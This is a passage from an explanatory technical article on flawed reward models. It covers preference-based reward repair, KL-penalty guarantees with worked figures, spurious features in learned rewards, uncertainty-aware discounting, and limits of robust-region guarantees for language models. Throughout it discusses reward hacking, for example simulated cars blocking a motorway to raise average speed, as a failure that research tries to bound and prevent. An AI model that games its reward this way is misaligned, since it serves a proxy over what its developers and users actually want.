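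The regret bound does not cover the tested version, because that version omits the extra exploration and the true rewards are mostly not linear in features that a developer would know in advance. Under a separate theorem, a policy that has stopped changing does at least as well as the reference policy. This theorem needs no linear features, but it does require the repaired reward to agree with every recorded preference. It also assumes that preferences are noise-free and reflect regret, whereas the experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward.

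Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks with flawed proxy rewards. In one, the reward for a pandemic restrictions policy omits the political damage lockdowns cause. In another, a fleet of self-driving cars maximises average speed by blocking a motorway entrance. Their method beat the reference policy in all four tasks, and after the first round of comparisons no alternative method did better. The results average only three runs, and the preferences came from the true reward function instead of people. In a task on insulin dosing, optimising the repaired reward for longer eventually made the policy worse.

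### Staying close to a reference policy

Language-model training usually limits optimisation with a penalty. Let π₀ be a reference policy, typically the model after it has learned to imitate good answers. The new policy π maximises

average learned reward − λ · KL(π, π₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π₀ and a larger λ keeps the two closer together. For each prompt, the solution multiplies the reference probability of an answer by exp(r̂/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

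This gives a guarantee if the learned reward lies between 0 and 1. No answer can then become more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as before, so an average absolute error of x under the reference policy becomes at most e^(1/λ)·x under the new one. The new policy also has at least as high an average learned reward as the reference. Together, these facts imply that optimisation can lower the average true reward by at most

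(1 + e^(1/λ)) · x

With x = 0.01, this is 0.04 for λ = 1 but 1.5 for λ = 0.2, which exceeds the range of rewards. The guarantee also compares the policy only with the reference, not with the best possible policy.

The protection can disappear abruptly as λ falls. In the case where one answer in 10,000 has a false score of 10, about 1.3% of the new policy's answers have false scores at λ = 2, 57% at λ = 1, and nearly all at λ = 0.5.

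Staying close helps less if the misleading property is already common. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the learned reward as

r̂ = α·q + (1 − α)·s

where q is the probability that an answer is truly acceptable and s is a spurious feature. Gans describes a two-point example in which optimisation lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. A constructed version has a short answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0, and a long one with q = 0.2 and s = 1. With α = 0.5, their learned rewards are 0.4 and 0.6. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, 50% of its answers are acceptable. Optimisation reduces this to 47% with λ = 1 and to 27% with λ = 0.1.

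If α = 1, the learned reward is correct and optimising it cannot lower average acceptability. Gans therefore recommends a larger λ when the reward may be wrong.

A different approach is to trust the learned reward less where it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards when several value estimates disagree or when annotators do. The method cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests that included simple grid worlds. The paper proves that learning converges, but not that regret is low, and the method assumes that large errors coincide with high uncertainty. A hidden feature can break this assumption. In the example with factual errors, all estimates would converge on the same misleading weight, and raters who noticed the errors would agree about each answer.

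### Could a robust region hold for language models?

A guarantee based on the robust region would allow large errors and need no reference policy. But it would require every exact fit to d independent comparisons to rank the best answer first. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers to each prompt. Many of them differ only by a comma or a synonym, so there may not be a single best one.

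Near-duplicates create a more serious problem. Suppose changing one word makes an answer slightly worse but moves its features slightly in a direction that usually indicates quality. An exact fit that includes this pair gives the direction a negative weight, which can be large because the difference in features is small. The fit may prefer a terrible answer, as in the earlier example where a line through two neighbouring actions ranked the best action last. With thousands of features, a fit can contain thousands of such pairs. The condition will fail unless the reward is almost exactly linear, even across tiny changes of wording.

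A weaker condition is more plausible. It could apply only to the comparisons developers collect and the answers the reference policy is likely to produce, and require only that the choice be close to the best. But developers would need to know a good deal about the true reward to verify it, and it might no longer hold once optimisation changed which answers are common.

The theorem also doesn't cover neural reward models, because its proof relies on writing each fit as an average of exact linear fits. A more flexible model has less misfit but needs more data to determine the reward. At the extreme, a model with a separate weight for every answer can express any reward, and its only exact fit is the true reward. Every reward with a single best answer is then in the robust region, but determining the weights would require judgements that connect all 10⁴⁷⁰ answers.
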